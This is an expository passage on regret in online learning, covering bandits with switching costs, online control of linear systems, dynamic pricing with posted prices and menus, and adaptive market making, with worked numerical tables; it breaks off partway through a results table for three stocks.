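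The random walk in this example would wander about 1,000 from its starting point. Independent noise would stay between 0 and 1, but a learner could average it out by playing the same action repeatedly. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) found a process that stays in that range and still hides the gap. In this *multi-scale random walk*, the value in round t is the value in an earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is t with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176, and round 176 on round 160. The table compares the three processes for a million rounds.

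| Process | Noise terms in one loss | Noisy readings of the gap per switch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Random walk | up to 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Multi-scale random walk | up to 20 | up to 20 |

Each loss stays in range because it sums only a few noise terms. The learner gets only a few readings from each switch, so it has to keep switching. The resulting lower bound on regret is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log T.

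*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) closed the remaining gap in November. The exact rate is K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/K) when this is less than T, so playing one action throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner switches between two actions at a random time in each block and compares the average losses just before and after the switch, over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds. Several of these windows are informative in the multi-scale walk, so the learner gets more information from each switch. With ten arms and a million rounds, the logarithm lowers the rate by a factor of about five, but the result does not specify the constants.

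The lower bound requires correlated losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret of nearly √T is possible with only about log log T switches per arm.

*Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) allows the learner a fixed number of switches instead of penalizing each one. The table shows the paper's rates for ten actions and a million rounds, without constants or powers of log T.

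| Switches allowed | Regret, full feedback | Regret, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,000 | 316,000 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 82,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 3,200 |

With full feedback, more than about 1,500 switches are of no use. With bandit feedback, every increase in the budget lowers the regret.

### Full feedback does not reveal the past that didn't happen

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that full feedback does not protect the learner from every adversary with a short memory, using one that remembers two rounds. In each round, this adversary gives both actions the same loss, equal to what the learner's previous action would have lost in the bandit game above, including any switching cost. Because the two losses are identical, the learner gets no more information from seeing both than from seeing one. It needs to know what the loss would have been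 if it had acted differently a round earlier, and full feedback doesn't include that.

The table gives the resulting rates of policy regret for a fixed number of actions, ignoring logarithms.

| Adversary | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Bounded memory of at least two rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

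Exp3 has published √T guarantees against adaptive adversaries, which seem to contradict the last two rows. Those guarantees concern static regret.

### Controlling a system with a state

A machine, a vehicle or a heating system also carries the effects of past decisions forward, as does a market maker's inventory. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, study systems that follow the equation

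x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.

Here x_t is the state, u_t is the learner's action, and w_t is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The matrices A and B are fixed and known. An adversary chooses the disturbances, within a fixed size limit, and a convex cost c_t(x_t, u_t) for each round. The comparator is the best linear controller, which plays u = −Kx for a fixed matrix K. Its cost is computed on the states it would have reached under the same disturbances, so regret against it is a form of policy regret.

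The theorem about unlimited memory doesn't apply because the comparators are stable, so the effects of old decisions fade. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature follows x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, and the controller plays u = −0.5x. Each disturbance loses half its effect every round, and after 20 rounds about a millionth remains. With u = −0.1x, the same decay takes 131 rounds. Over T rounds, it is therefore enough to consider roughly the last log T decisions, multiplied by a constant that is larger when the decay is slower.

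Fading memory isn't enough on its own, because the cost is generally not a convex function of K. In the example, a controller u = −kx turns three successive disturbances into the state (1 − k)²w₁ + (1 − k)w₂ + w₃, which is not linear in k. Agarwal and colleagues therefore learn a different kind of controller:

u_t = −K₀x_t + M₁w_{t−1} + M₂w_{t−2} + … + M_H w_{t−H}

K₀ is any fixed stabilising matrix. The learner can work out each past disturbance from the states it has seen. The states are linear in the matrices M, so the cost is convex in M. With H of order log T, these controllers can match every stable linear controller almost exactly.

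Each round, the learner computes what the cost would have been if it had used its current matrices for the last H rounds, and takes a gradient step on that cost. Its actual cost differs because the matrices changed during those rounds. With step size η and gradients of norm at most G, the matrices move by at most ηG per step and ηGH over H rounds, so the two costs differ by at most order ηGH² per round. If η is of order 1/√T, these differences add up to order √T over T rounds. The total regret is also of order √T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the system.

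This regret is lower than the T^(2/3) that an adversary with bounded memory can force even when the learner has full feedback. Here the learner knows A and B and sees the whole cost function, so it can calculate what would have happened if it had acted differently.

*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) makes the connection to switching costs precise. The learner simulates the trajectory that each comparator would have followed, uses an ordinary online learning algorithm to choose or average among these trajectories, and steers the real system towards the result. Its regret is at most the learning algorithm's regret plus the cost of steering whenever the target trajectory changes. Under some further conditions, no control algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor that depends only on the system. With N comparators, which may be nonlinear, the regret is of order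 √(T log N), as in the experts problem. When the learner doesn't know the dynamics and sees only its own costs, an algorithm that Xu cites has regret of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3), the rate for bandits with switching costs.

*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) improves the regret rate to order log T for arbitrary disturbances when the costs are known quadratic functions. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) points out that a fixed linear controller, used as the comparator, may perform poorly when the costs change over time, so matching it may not mean performing well.

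### When the dynamics change

If A and B change during the game, as they do for a drone in changing weather, one fixed controller may perform badly throughout. *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2022) compares the learner with the best controller on every block of rounds. In its model, the learner sees the current matrices right after it acts. Its method converts a controller with low static regret into one whose adaptive regret is of order √C up to logarithmic factors, where C is the total cost of the best fixed controller over the whole game.

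Adapting is harder here than in problems without a state, because the learner's past decisions still affect its losses. This favors changing decisions slowly, even though a changing environment calls for quick changes. Gradu and colleagues prove that when losses depend on past decisions, adaptive regret is at least of order √T in the worst case, even if the losses are strongly convex. When strongly convex losses depend only on the current decision, Hazan and Seshadhri's method achieves adaptive regret of order log² T.

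In *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022) study the case where the learner never sees the system's matrices. It observes only the next state, so it cannot directly separate the effect of its action from that of the disturbance. They prove that any algorithm can have regret of order σT against the natural classes of comparators, where σ² is the average squared deviation of the system's response from its mean. For σ = 0.05 and a million rounds, σT is 50,000, before constants. This bound grows linearly with T unless σ shrinks as the game gets longer.

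Their algorithm has regret of order σL + T^(2/3) on every block of L rounds, with σ measured on that block. The second term arises because the learner estimates the dynamics by playing random actions in a fraction T^(−1/3) of the periods into which it divides the game. In a game of a million rounds this term is about 10,000 on every block, so the guarantee is useless on blocks shorter than that, even if nothing changes. Minasyan and colleagues show that no algorithm can estimate the system with strongly adaptive regret when each estimate adds to the learner's loss, for much the same reason that bandit algorithms can't be strongly adaptive.

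Changing dynamics also make the comparator harder to find. Finding a fixed rule u = Kx whose cost is within a small constant factor of the best is NP-hard, even if all the matrices and costs are known in advance and there are no disturbances.

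## Setting a price when only purchases are seen

A shop that posts a price sees only whether each customer buys. A customer who buys at $6 might also have paid $7, and one who leaves might have paid $5. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton turned this into a regret problem in their 2003 paper, *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the paper started the study of learning from posted prices and connected it to bandits.

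The seller has an unlimited supply of some item, such as a song. T buyers arrive one at a time, and each has a *value* between 0 and 1, the most they would pay. Each round goes as follows:

1. The seller posts a price p.
2. The buyer buys if their value is at least p, and otherwise leaves.
3. The seller earns p from a sale and nothing from a refusal, and sees only which of the two happened.

Seeing only whether the buyer purchases gives the seller slightly more than bandit feedback. A sale at 0.6 shows that every lower price would also have sold, and a refusal at 0.6 shows that every higher price would have failed. But after a sale the seller doesn't know whether 0.7 would have sold, and after a refusal it doesn't know whether 0.5 would have.

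Suppose five buyers have values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Fixed price | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.69 | 3 | 2.07 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 0.71 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 |

The best fixed price is 0.70, which earns 2.10. A price of 0.69 earns 0.01 less on each of the three sales, while 0.71 loses one sale and about a third of the revenue. Good pricing algorithms therefore tend to err on the low side.

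### One unknown value

If all buyers have the same unknown value, the seller can find it by binary search, posting the midpoint of the range of possible values and discarding half the range each time. With a million buyers, 20 prices narrow the range to a width of less than a millionth, and then posting its lower end loses at most 1 in total. But each refusal during the search loses a whole sale, so the regret over T buyers can be of order log T.

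Kleinberg and Leighton's method raises the price from below in small steps. Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) give a short proof in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, where the seller knows the value to within a range of width w and raises the price from the bottom of that range in steps of w².

- Each sale loses at most w, and at most 1/w steps fit into the range, so the sales lose at most 1 in total.
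- The first refusal loses at most 1 and leaves a range of width w².

Each such phase adds at most 2 to the regret. The width shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then about one in four billion. Five phases are enough for a million buyers, and the total regret is at most about 12. A trillion buyers require only one more phase. The regret is therefore of order log log T, and Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no algorithm posting single prices can do better.

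### Values drawn from a distribution

Now suppose each value is an independent draw from an unknown distribution. A price p sells with probability D(p), called the *demand curve*, and earns p · D(p) on average. In every round, the comparator posts the price with the highest average revenue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the problem to Michael Rothschild, who treated it as a two-armed bandit in 1974. Rothschild noticed that a seller who always posts the price that looks best can stay at a bad one forever, because the seller learns nothing about the other prices.

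The survey gives the regret rate for random values as √T. As Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026) explain in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, Kleinberg and Leighton's √T result assumes that the revenue curve has a single, smooth, rounded peak. A price at distance x from such a peak loses only about x² per round. If the seller uses only K evenly spaced prices, one of them is within 1/K of the peak, so the restriction adds about T/K² to the regret. Ruling out a price i steps from the peak takes about (K/i)⁴ rounds, each losing about (i/K)², which adds about (K/i)². Over all the prices, this comes to about K². With a million buyers and 32 prices, T/K² and K² are both about 1,000, which is √T.

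Without such assumptions about the distribution, the best possible regret rate is T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Revenue curves can have several peaks or sudden drops, for example when many buyers have the same value. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet, 2018) studies buyers who have only K possible values. Even if the seller knows these values in advance, its regret can be of order √(KT), as in a bandit problem with K arms.

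### Arbitrary values and the price grid

When an adversary chooses the values, the comparator is the best fixed price in hindsight. There are infinitely many prices, so the seller can't treat each one as an arm, but it can restrict itself to a grid of K prices, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1.

1. Let p* be the best fixed price for the sequence, and round it down to the nearest price on the grid.
2. Every buyer who would buy at p* also buys at the lower price, and pays at most 1/K less. The best grid price therefore earns at most T/K less than p*.
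3. The seller runs Exp3 on the grid, with regret of at most √(2KT ln K) against the best grid price.

If p* is below 1/K, rounding down gives a price of zero, but this also loses at most T/K. Rounding up has no such guarantee, because if every buyer's value is exactly 0.70, a price of 0.71 earns nothing.

The total regret is at most T/K + √(2KT ln K). The table shows this bound for a million buyers.

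| Prices on the grid | Regret from rounding | Regret from learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 6,800 | 106,800 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30,300 | 40,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 117,500 | 118,500 |

Without constants and logarithms, the two parts of the regret bound are T/K and √(KT). They are equal when K = T^(1/3), which is 100 here, and each is then T^(2/3), or 10,000. With them included, the bound is smallest, at 38,700, for a grid of about 68 prices. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed price of 0.5 earns about 250,000, so the seller's expected revenue is at least about 211,000.

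The rounding argument assumes only that a lower price never sells less. *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* (Zhang, Wang and Luo, 2026) applies it to a retailer whose stock of a perishable crop varies from day to day. When the crop sells out, the retailer doesn't learn how much more it could have sold. The regret is still of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparator can have a different price for each stock level.

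### Why single prices cannot do better

In *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply*, Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues (2011) credit Kleinberg and Leighton with a lower bound on regret that nearly matches T^(2/3). The bound comes from hiding a slightly better price among many equally good ones.

Suppose every buyer's value is at least 0.5, and a price p between 0.5 and 1 sells with probability 1/(2p). Every price in this range earns exactly 0.5 on average. Now choose a narrow interval, such as 0.70 to 0.71, and raise every value inside it to 0.71. A price of 0.71 now earns about 0.507, while prices outside the interval sell as often as before. The seller can notice the change only by posting prices inside the interval, where sales are at most about one percentage point more frequent. A sale at 0.60 does not show whether the buyer's value was in the interval.

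If the interval of better prices has width ε, it has about 1/ε possible positions. Checking each one takes about 1/ε² rounds, so finding the interval takes about 1/ε³ rounds, and the seller loses about ε per round until then. When ε = T^(−1/3), the search takes about as long as the whole game, and the regret is of order T^(2/3). With a million buyers, ε is 0.01, and checking each of the 50 intervals takes about 10,000 rounds, so checking them all takes about half the game. Because the example draws values independently from a fixed distribution, arbitrary values are no harder than random ones, up to logarithmic factors.

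### What a second option on the menu reveals

A seller who saw every buyer's value could run Hedge on a grid of 10,000 prices, which would lower the regret bound for a million buyers from 38,700 to about 2,250. Dai and colleagues show that a short menu can provide nearly the same information.

Each option on their menus gives the buyer the item with some probability for a stated payment. For example, suppose the seller wants to charge 0.50 but also wants to know whether the buyer's value is above 0.60. It can offer:

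- a 99% chance of getting the item, for 0.495
- the item for certain, for 0.501

A buyer with a value of 0.70 gains 0.198 on average from the 99% chance of getting the item and 0.199 from getting it for certain, so they choose certainty. With a value of 0.55 the gains are 0.0495 and 0.049, so they choose the 99% chance. A buyer whose value is below 0.50 buys nothing. The seller therefore learns from the choice whether the value is below 0.50, between 0.50 and 0.60, or above 0.60. The average revenue is the same as if the seller had posted 0.50 with probability 0.99 and 0.60 with probability 0.01. If the seller already knew the distribution of values, no menu could earn more than the best single price, so a menu helps only by giving the seller information about buyers' values.

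Testing an interval takes fewer buyers than testing a price because the result is less noisy. If a price sells about half the time, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 10,000 buyers. If only 1% of buyers have values in an interval, their count fluctuates much less, and detecting a change of the same size takes about 100 buyers. Checking 1/ε intervals then takes about 1/ε² rounds instead of 1/ε³, and the regret falls to order √T.

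When buyers' values are random, two options are enough. The algorithm keeps a set of prices whose revenue is close to the best, tests the intervals between them, discards the worse prices and repeats with twice the precision. Few buyers can have values between two good prices that are close together, since the higher price would otherwise lose too many sales. The tests therefore have little noise, and one end of each interval always has revenue close to the best.

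For arbitrary values, Dai and colleagues use three options, one for the price the seller wants to charge and two for the ends of an interval to test. Their algorithm runs Hedge on a grid of T + 1 prices, and needs an estimate of what each price would have earned:

1. It divides the price range into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The range below any grid price splits into at most about log T of these intervals.
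2. In each round it tests one of the intervals, chosen at random, and uses importance weighting to estimate which intervals contain the buyer's value.
3. From these it estimates whether each grid price would have sold, and updates Hedge.

Each value lies in only one interval of each length, so the noise grows with log² T instead of with the number of prices. The table lists the regret rates against the best fixed price, ignoring logarithmic factors.

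| Buyers' values | Single price | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |
| Arbitrary | T^(2/3) | open | √T |

Even an infinite menu can't reduce regret below order √T. A menu of two options may not be enough to reach that rate when buyers' values are arbitrary, because the seller can test only intervals that start or end at the price it wants to charge, and its estimates can be extremely large, whether positive or negative.

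If the seller replaces Hedge with Fixed-Share, its regret is of order √(ST), up to logarithms, against any sequence of prices with at most S changes, but the seller must know S in advance. For a million buyers and S = 100, √(ST) is 10,000. A seller posting single prices could run EXP3.S on a grid of prices, but its regret would be of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is about 46,000 for the same S and T.

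These results are about very long games. For arbitrary values, the three-option bound with its constant set to 1 is √(T ln³ T), or about 51,000 for a million buyers, which is higher than the grid's 38,700. The two-option bound of √T · log⁴ T is smaller than T only beyond about 200 billion buyers. The method also assumes that buyers respond to tiny differences. The two-option proof uses probabilities that differ by 1/T², which is one in a trillion for a million buyers. A difference of 0.001 would add at most 1,000 to the regret, but buyers would still have to respond to a thousandth of the gap between their value and the test price.

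### The full surplus as a benchmark

A fixed price can be a poor comparator when values change over time. The most demanding alternative is the *full surplus*, the sum of the buyers' values, which a seller would earn by charging each buyer exactly their value. For the five buyers above, the full surplus is 3.30, while the best fixed price earns 2.10.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the full surplus, just as none can against the best action of each round. If a fair coin decides whether each buyer's value is 0.5 or 1, no price earns more than 0.5 per buyer on average, while the full surplus averages 0.75. Over a million buyers, any seller's regret against the full surplus therefore averages at least 250,000. Always charging 0.5 has an average regret of about 200 against the best fixed price.

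The full surplus is a more realistic target when values change slowly. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of display advertising. An auction for advertising space often has only one bidder, who offers just over the minimum price or doesn't bid. The platform is in effect posting a price to that bidder, whose value drifts as they spend their budget.

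Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, assume that the total change in value from one buyer to the next is at most V, and that the seller knows V. Their algorithm's regret against the full surplus is of order √(TV), up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the seller restarts after a refusal

In the bandit problem of Besbes and colleagues, restarting Exp3 on a schedule was enough, because an arm's reward can't fall by more than the variation budget allows. In pricing, revenue can fall by much more than the buyer's value does. Suppose the seller has found that the value is 0.700 and charges exactly that. If the value falls to 0.699, the buyer refuses and revenue drops to zero. A total change of 0.001 can therefore cost the seller 0.699 in every round until it lowers the price.

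If the value instead rises from 0.700 to 0.900, the seller keeps making sales at 0.700 and never notices that it is missing 0.200 of revenue in every round.

Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's algorithm deals with the two problems separately:

1. It uses binary search to find a range of width δ for the value.
2. It then charges δ less than the lower end of the range.
3. If a buyer refuses this price, it starts again from step 1.
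4. It also starts again after a rounds, even if every buyer has accepted.

If the seller restarted the search only on a schedule, an adversary could lower the value slightly after each search, and the seller would sell nothing until the next restart. If the seller restarted only after a refusal, it would miss increases in the value. If the value rose by 0.2 after the first search and stayed there, the seller would lose about 200,000 over a million rounds.

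The margin δ limits the number of restarts after refusals. The seller charges δ less than a price that some buyer accepted since the last restart, so a refusal means that the value has fallen by more than δ. This can happen at most V/δ times. For a million buyers and V = 1, the algorithm sets δ = √(V/T) = 0.001 and a = √(T/V) = 1,000. The regret bound has four parts:

- There are at most 1,000 scheduled restarts and 1,000 restarts after refusals. Together with the start of the game, this makes 2,001 searches of up to 10 rounds, which lose at most 20,010.
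- Charging less than the estimated value loses at most 2δ per round, or 2,000.
- Changes in value between restarts lose at most aV, or 1,000.
- The refusals that trigger restarts lose at most 1,000.

The total is about 24,000, or 0.024 per buyer. Most of it comes from the searches, so restarting less often lowers it. With δ = 0.0037 and restarts every 3,700 rounds, the bound falls to about 16,300.

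The lower bound comes from Paes Leme and colleagues. The million rounds are divided into 1,000 periods, and in each period a coin flip decides whether the value rises or falls by a millionth per round, starting from about 0.5. If the seller always prices low enough that it would sell even if the value were falling, it loses about 1 over the period when the value is rising. If it ever charges more, it loses a sale worth about 0.5 when the value is falling. Either way the average loss is at least about 0.25 per period, so the total is of order 1,000, which is √(TV) for V = 1. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam state their own lower bound only for algorithms that don't randomise.

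Paes Leme and colleagues show that if the buyer's value changes by at most ε per round, binary search can keep the seller's average error in estimating it to order ε. The average revenue loss is larger, of order √ε, because it comes from the risk of refusals and not from poor knowledge of the value. For ε = 0.000001, the error is about 0.000001 and the loss about 0.001. If the value follows a random walk instead of being chosen by an adversary, the loss falls to order ε^(2/3), or about 0.0001, because random steps partly cancel out and the seller can wait longer between searches.

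The algorithm doesn't need to know ε, as long as the limit on the changes doesn't increase over time. It starts with a very small guess and doubles it whenever a buyer's response contradicts it. To detect increases in the buyer's value, it occasionally posts a price at the top of its estimated range.

Feng and Rezaeimoghadam also let buyers differ in ways the seller can observe. Each buyer's value is a weighted sum of d known features, such as location, and the hidden weights change by at most V in total. The regret is of order d² + d^(3/2)√(TV), up to logarithms. Binary search no longer works, because a tiny change in the weights between two nearly identical buyers can lead the seller to a narrow but completely wrong estimate for a different buyer. The algorithm therefore keeps several estimates with different tolerances for change and searches again whenever any of them is too wide.

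### A fixed price or the full surplus when demand is seasonal

Paes Leme and colleagues compare the full surplus with the revenue from the best fixed price when the buyer's value rises steadily from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and repeats. The full surplus is about T/2. The best fixed price is 0.5, which sells half the time and earns T/4. They show that Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm, which competes with the best fixed price, falls short of the full surplus by an amount of order T on this sequence.

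Neither benchmark depends on the order in which buyers arrive. The revenue from a fixed price depends only on how many buyers have values above it, and the full surplus is the sum of all buyers' values. The table compares two orderings of the same million buyers, one in five slow seasons of 200,000 buyers each and the other random.

| | Seasonal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Full surplus | 500,000 | 500,000 |
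| Best fixed price | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Total change in value, V | 10 | about 333,000 |
| Guaranteed by Exp3 on a price grid | 211,000 | 211,000 |
| Guaranteed by the restart algorithm | 430,000 | nothing |

In random order, past buyers reveal almost nothing about the next one, so no seller can expect to earn much more than 250,000. Even the best possible seller therefore has a regret of about 250,000 against the full surplus. In seasonal order, a seller with no regret against the best fixed price may still earn at least 180,000 less than it could have. The best fixed price is therefore a good benchmark when buyers differ unpredictably, but the full surplus is better when the value changes slowly.

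The fixed price also has the advantage when seasons are short. With seasons of 2,000 buyers, V is 1,000 and the restart algorithm guarantees only about 59,000, far less than Exp3. With the constants in the proof, the restart algorithm's guarantee exceeds what the best fixed price earns only when seasons last more than about 10,000 buyers. The restart algorithm also needs a reliable upper limit on V, while Exp3's guarantee holds for any sequence of values.

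One compromise is to compare the seller with one who can change price a limited number of times. In the slow seasons above, a seller who sets a new price each time the value moves by 0.1 needs at most 99 changes and earns about 450,000. Unlike the full surplus, this benchmark does not assume the seller could have known each buyer's exact value. But the best regret rates against it require menus, and the logarithmic factors in those rates make the guarantee useless for a million buyers.

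All these benchmarks also treat the buyers' values as given and assume that buyers respond honestly. The restart algorithm responds to a refusal by searching for a lower price, so a regular buyer, such as the single advertiser, could refuse a good price on purpose to get a lower one. Dai and colleagues list buyers who plan ahead in this way as an open problem.

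## Market making as a choice among spreads

A market maker posts two prices at once, a bid at which it buys and a higher ask at which it sells, and tries to earn the difference, called the spread, many times a day. If it buys 100 shares from one trader at $20.00 and sells them to another at $20.02, it earns $2. Traders accept the slightly worse price because they don't have to wait for someone who wants the opposite trade.

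Buyers and sellers rarely arrive in equal numbers, which puts the maker at risk. A maker that buys more than it sells builds up an *inventory*. Maran, Restelli and Stradi (2026) point out in *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* that its profit then depends on the asset's value as well as on the spread. If the price falls by 10 cents while the maker holds 500 shares, it loses $50, which is what a 2-cent spread earns on 2,500 shares. Inventory can also be negative, when the maker has sold shares it doesn't own, and it then loses money if the price rises. Some imbalances come from traders with better information, such as one who sells to the maker knowing that the price is about to fall.

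### How price movements become profit

Chakraborty and Kearns (2011), in *Market Making and Mean Reversion*, worked out exactly how much a very simple market maker earns. After every price change it offers to buy one share at each cent below the current price and to sell one share at each cent above it. These are *limit orders*, which trade only if the price reaches them. Let K be the sum of all price movements up and down, and z the difference between the first and last prices, both in cents. The profit in cents is

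(K − z²)/2.

When the price rises from 100 to 101 cents, the maker sells a share at 101, and when it falls back to 100, the maker buys one back, earning 1 cent. All but |z| of the trades pair up like this. The unpaired trades make up the inventory, and they lose money because the price kept moving in the same direction after each one.

If the price moves by 1,000 cents in total and ends 10 cents from where it started, the maker earns 450 cents. If it ends 40 cents away, the maker loses 300. On a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down a cent in each round, K equals T and z² averages T, so the expected profit is zero. Every other trading rule also has zero expected profit on such a walk, so no rule can guarantee a profit on all price paths. A regret bound is a weaker guarantee that the maker will do nearly as well as the best market maker in some family.

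### Strategies with a fixed spread

The family in Abernethy and Kale (2013), *Adaptive Market Making via Online Learning*, consists of strategies S(b), each of which keeps a window of prices of width b. The window starts at the opening price and extends b cents above it. With prices in whole cents, each round goes as follows:

1. The strategy offers to buy one share at every price below the window and to sell one share at every price above it.
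2. The market price moves, and every order that it reaches or passes trades at the order's own price.
3. If the new price is outside the window, the window shifts just far enough to include it.

The table follows S(2) through a short path. Prices and cash are in cents.

| Round | Price | Trades | New window | Inventory | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | 100–102 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | buys at 99 and 98 | 98–100 | 2 | −197 |
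| 3 | 101 | sells at 101 | 99–101 | 1 | −96 |
| 4 | 102 | sells at 102 | 100–102 | 0 | 6 |

The share bought at 98 pairs with the sale at 101, and the share bought at 99 with the sale at 102. Each pair earns 3 cents. This is one cent more than the width of the window because the orders start one cent outside it. Abernethy and Kale omit the extra cent and say that a matched pair earns b.

If the price had instead fallen from 100 to 90 and stayed there, S(2) would have bought ten shares at prices from 99 down to 90. They would be worth 90 each, a total loss of 45 cents.

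A wide window earns more on each pair, but the price moves it less, so it trades less. Suppose the price keeps swinging between two levels s cents apart. Once the window settles into the pattern, each full swing, down and back up, earns (s − b)(b + 1) cents if b is smaller than s, and nothing otherwise.

| Window width | 3-cent swings | 10-cent swings | 50-cent swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 98 |
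| 2 | 3 | 24 | 144 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 410 |

The best width depends on how the price will move, which the maker doesn't know. Choosing it looks like the experts problem, with one expert for each of N widths.

Gradient descent on b is not an option because it requires profit to be a concave function of b. In the table, profit falls to zero and then stays flat, but a concave function that has started to fall can't level off. According to the NIPS review page for *Adaptive Market Making via Online Learning*, a reviewer suggested such methods, but Abernethy and Kale had ruled them out for lack of concavity.

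### Why each strategy's inventory matters

The experts problem assumes that a learner who follows expert i in some round gets expert i's payoff for that round. Here the payoff depends on the inventory the expert already holds, which is a state, like the temperature of a room in the control problems. Suppose S(5) holds 40 shares and S(20) holds 50, and the price rises by a cent. S(5) gains 40 cents on its inventory and S(20) gains 50. A learner that switches from S(5) to S(20) just before the rise still has 40 shares, so it doesn't get S(20)'s payoff unless it first buys ten more.

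Abernethy and Kale handle it in much the same way as the method that simulates each controller's trajectory and steers the real system towards the chosen one. The price path doesn't depend on the maker's trades in their model, so the maker can calculate what every S(b) would hold and earn, which amounts to full feedback. It also means that static and policy regret are the same here. In each round the maker does the following:

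1. It gives each strategy a weight, using Hedge with the strategies' gains in place of losses.
2. It places every strategy's limit orders, scaled by that strategy's weight.
3. When the weights change, it buys or sells enough shares to hold the weighted average of the strategies' inventories. For this it uses a *market order*, which trades immediately at the current price.

Abernethy and Kale show that the strategies' inventories are never far apart, which limits the cost of the third step. They prove that a strategy's inventory always equals the distance its window has moved down since the start, as the table for S(2) illustrates, and that a narrow window always stays inside a wider one. The lower ends of two windows with widths b′ < b are therefore at most b − b′ apart, so the strategies' inventories differ by at most b − b′ shares.

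For widths of 1 and 100 cents, the two strategies' inventories never differ by more than 99 shares. If the price falls by $10 without interruption, both strategies end up with about 1,000 shares and lose a lot of money, but regret does not include losses that all the comparators share.

### The regret bound

Let B be the widest window and Δ the largest price move in one round, both in cents. The proof has three steps:

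1. In any round, every strategy's gain is the smallest inventory among them times the price change, plus or minus at most G = 2ΔB + Δ². The term with B comes from the differences in inventory, and Δ² from the round's new trades, which involve at most Δ shares at prices at most Δ from the new one. The first part is the same for all strategies, so their gains differ by at most 2G.
2. Hedge's regret is therefore of order G√(T ln N), however large the inventories become.
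3. The market orders that adjust the inventory trade one round late, when the price may have moved by up to Δ. This loses at most G/2 times the total change in the weights. With the learning rate that Abernethy and Kale choose, (1/2G)√(ln N / t) in later rounds, the losses are at most G√(ln N / t) per round and add up to at most 2G√(T ln N).

The total regret is at most

13G√(T ln N).

Moving between strategies therefore doesn't change the √T rate, just as switching costs don't change it with full feedback. A reviewer suggested algorithms that rarely switch, including the Shrinking Dartboard method, but Abernethy and Kale replied that these would be no improvement because their expected number of switches is also of order √(T ln N).

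A second version replaces Hedge with *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, which adds random bonuses to the strategies' past profits and follows the one with the highest total. The maker weights each strategy by its probability of having the highest total. This version's regret bound is 7G√(T ln N) if T is known.

### The experiment on three stocks

Abernethy and Kale tested both versions on records of trades in Hewlett-Packard (HPQ), Microsoft (MSFT) and Walmart (WMT) shares from 6 to 10 May 2013, treating each trade as a round. The ten window widths were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100 cents, with one share on offer at each cent outside the window. They also tested follow-the-leader and a uniform average of the ten strategies. The table shows the final profit in cents, rounded, for all fifteen runs.

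| Stock, day | Trades | Best fixed spread | Hedge | Perturbed leader | Follow-the-leader | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPQ, 6 May | 7,128 | 668 | 370 | 434 | 638 | 301 |
| HPQ, 7 May | 13,194 | 558 | 620 | −42 | 19 | 101 |
| HPQ, 8 May | 12,016 | 186 | 340 | −568 | −242 | −720 |
| HPQ, 9 May | 14,804 | 1,058 | 891 | 327 | 214 | 591 |
| HPQ, 10 May | 14,005 | 512 | 639 | −446 | −554 | 346 |
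| MSFT, 6 May | 29,481 | 1,072 | 1,063 | −1,547 | −1,300 | 543 |
| MSFT, 7 May | 34,017 | 1,260 | 1,157 | 1,048 | 1,247 | 64 |
| MSFT, 8 May | 38,664 | 2,074 | 2,065 | 1,669 | 2,074 | 939 |
| MSFT, 9 May | 34,386 | 1,813 | 1,803 | 1,535 | 1,811 | 656 |
| MSFT, 10 May | 27,641 | 1,236 | 1,250 | 556 | 590 | 751 |
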